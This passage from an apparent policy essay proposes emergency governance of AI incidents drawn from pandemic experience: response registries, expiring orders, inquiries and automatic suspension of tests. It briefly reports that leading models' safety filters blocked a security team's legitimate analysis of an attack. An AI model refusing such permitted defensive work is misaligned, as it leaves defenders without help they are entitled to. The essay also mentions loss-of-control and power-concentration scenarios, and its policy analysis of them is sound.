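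These results, including the figure of 12 out of 13, are very provisional. The researchers identified 65 abilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They chose the scenarios to be as varied as possible, so the proportions do not show how likely any crisis is. They rated an imaginary competent government and did not say what should trigger action. The advice to name a lead agency needs less evidence, because it takes few resources and the Medicare emails show officials working out during the incident whom to tell.

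In an earlier paper, Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and include little about what everyone should do if prevention fails. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, for which a public authority would publish a set of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps or conflicts, such as two companies each expecting the other to act first. It could keep the plans confidential.

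The registry would reward good plans with benefits such as access to public computing resources or government contracts. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it did nothing when its declared trigger occurred. Mengesha draws on research into climate negotiations, where cooperation collapses if people are unsure where the dangerous threshold lies, even when they all want to avoid crossing it. Companies that know how others will respond have less reason to hold back from cooperating.

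He gives three reasons why this is harder for AI than for nuclear accidents or disease. The categories of AI incidents are blurred, so standard procedures are hard to write. AI crises may be more severe and faster, so institutions cannot wait to learn from a series of them. And health and nuclear authorities built trust over decades of practice, whereas AI authorities would have to build it before the first major disaster.

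Mengesha concedes that a registry's scenarios might be too narrow, that companies might file plans they don't intend to follow, and that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios for their own benefit. A filed plan could also create false confidence, which was a problem in Britain in early 2020, when ministers relied on assurances that the country was well prepared. Regular exercises that involve the companies would be the best check, because a plan that nobody can carry out tends to fail in a drill.

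The Hugging Face attack gives a small example of what a drill could expose in advance, much as a check of stockpiles reveals a shortage of masks. When the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to use an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access.

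### An end date for each order

Emergency powers over AI need expiry dates even more than pandemic powers do, because the danger may have no recognizable end. American health secretaries renewed the COVID-19 emergency until May 2023 even though officials could count cases, whereas nobody could count the copies of a stolen AI model. An order that lasted until the threat was over might never end, like Hungary's state of danger, which ministers prolonged by citing a new threat.

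Each order should therefore have its own expiry date, whatever the state of the danger. An urgent order could bind a company for seven days, as with regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. The legislature would then vote, and it should be able to change the order as well as end it. If the problem persisted for months, ministers would have to propose ordinary legislation. The phases that Abraham and colleagues describe could help here, since a harm that had become "endemic and mitigated" would no longer justify emergency treatment.

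An expiry date does little to restrain a government with a safe majority. It works better when someone outside the majority can also go to court. AI companies can afford lawyers, but hospitals, schools and small firms that depend on a suspended model usually cannot, so a law should let them challenge an order too.

### Inquiries with access to company records

The law required Canada to hold its inquiry, so no one had to persuade the government to appoint it, and it reported within a year. Britain's inquiry will have taken five years by the time of its last report. An AI inquiry that slow would describe systems that companies had long since replaced.

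AI inquiries could be much faster than pandemic inquiries. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, because the evidence consisted of digital records in a few places. But an inquiry needs legal powers to get all the records. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review, and the company decided what outsiders would examine. To its credit, OpenAI covered the alerts of June and July in its technical report, but it was free to leave them out.

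The Australian case shows the limits of compelling only the government to release documents. Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for the government's documents, which showed how slowly officials had passed on the news but not why OpenAI waited 29 days to send its email. An inquiry with power over the company could ask the people who knew. The law should also make developers preserve their records from the moment they report an incident, before anyone decides to hold an inquiry.

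### If the system failed when it was needed

COVID-19 gives sceptics a strong case against copying any of these features. In early 2020 most governments had WHO's warning and the necessary laws, but did little until March. If a system that states built over fifteen years could not get ministers to act on a visible disease, there is little reason to expect a new one to make them act on a company's report about an AI model.

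Governments that chose to act could do so within days because they already had the power. The system failed where it relied on discretion, since nothing obliged a minister to respond to the alarm. An AI law can reduce that discretion, as Germany's automatic restrictions of 2021 did. The law could require a developer to suspend a test automatically after a serious alert and wait for a regulator's permission to resume. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have restarted its tests on 7 July on its own authority. The rule would sometimes stop harmless work, and companies would press the regulator to answer quickly, but a few days' delay to a test is a small loss compared with a lockdown.

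The sceptics are right that law cannot replace capacity. WHO's quick alarm over Ebola in 2026 did not prevent the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Mengesha answers similar doubts by arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by using it. This argument is persuasive for reporting and drills, which are easy to correct, but weaker for powers of compulsion, because a hasty statute can remain in force for decades.

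### If the system worked too well for governments

The opposite worry is that governments would find these powers too useful. The Title 42 expulsions outlasted any plausible health reason, and Hungary's government cited emergencies in disputes with teachers and local councils. The temptation would be greater with AI, because people increasingly use the same systems to find information and to speak. A minister who could suspend a model might do so to silence criticism or to punish a company that had refused a government contract. Officials would also be judging evidence the public could not see.

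In some crises the government might be the danger. Mengesha and colleagues include scenarios in which someone uses AI to concentrate power, with or without lawful authority to use it. They found that these scenarios, as well as loss of control, were especially hard for existing institutions to handle. A law that gives the executive all emergency powers over AI would be useless against an executive that was misusing AI, and might help it by removing a rival system.

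Abuse would be somewhat easier to prevent with AI than it was in the pandemic, for two reasons. An order would name a particular company and system, whereas a lockdown bound everyone, so a court could examine it quickly and suspend it without affecting the rest of the country. The government could also act through narrow measures, and if the law required it to try the mildest one that would work, judges could check whether it had. The remaining weakness is secrecy. In the Medicare case, a government official wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons while his staff were still securing the portal, but if the law let officials and companies agree to stay silent, the public couldn't judge either of them. Publishing every order, with reasons, within a few days would limit that risk, and officials could withhold technical details that an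 attacker might use.
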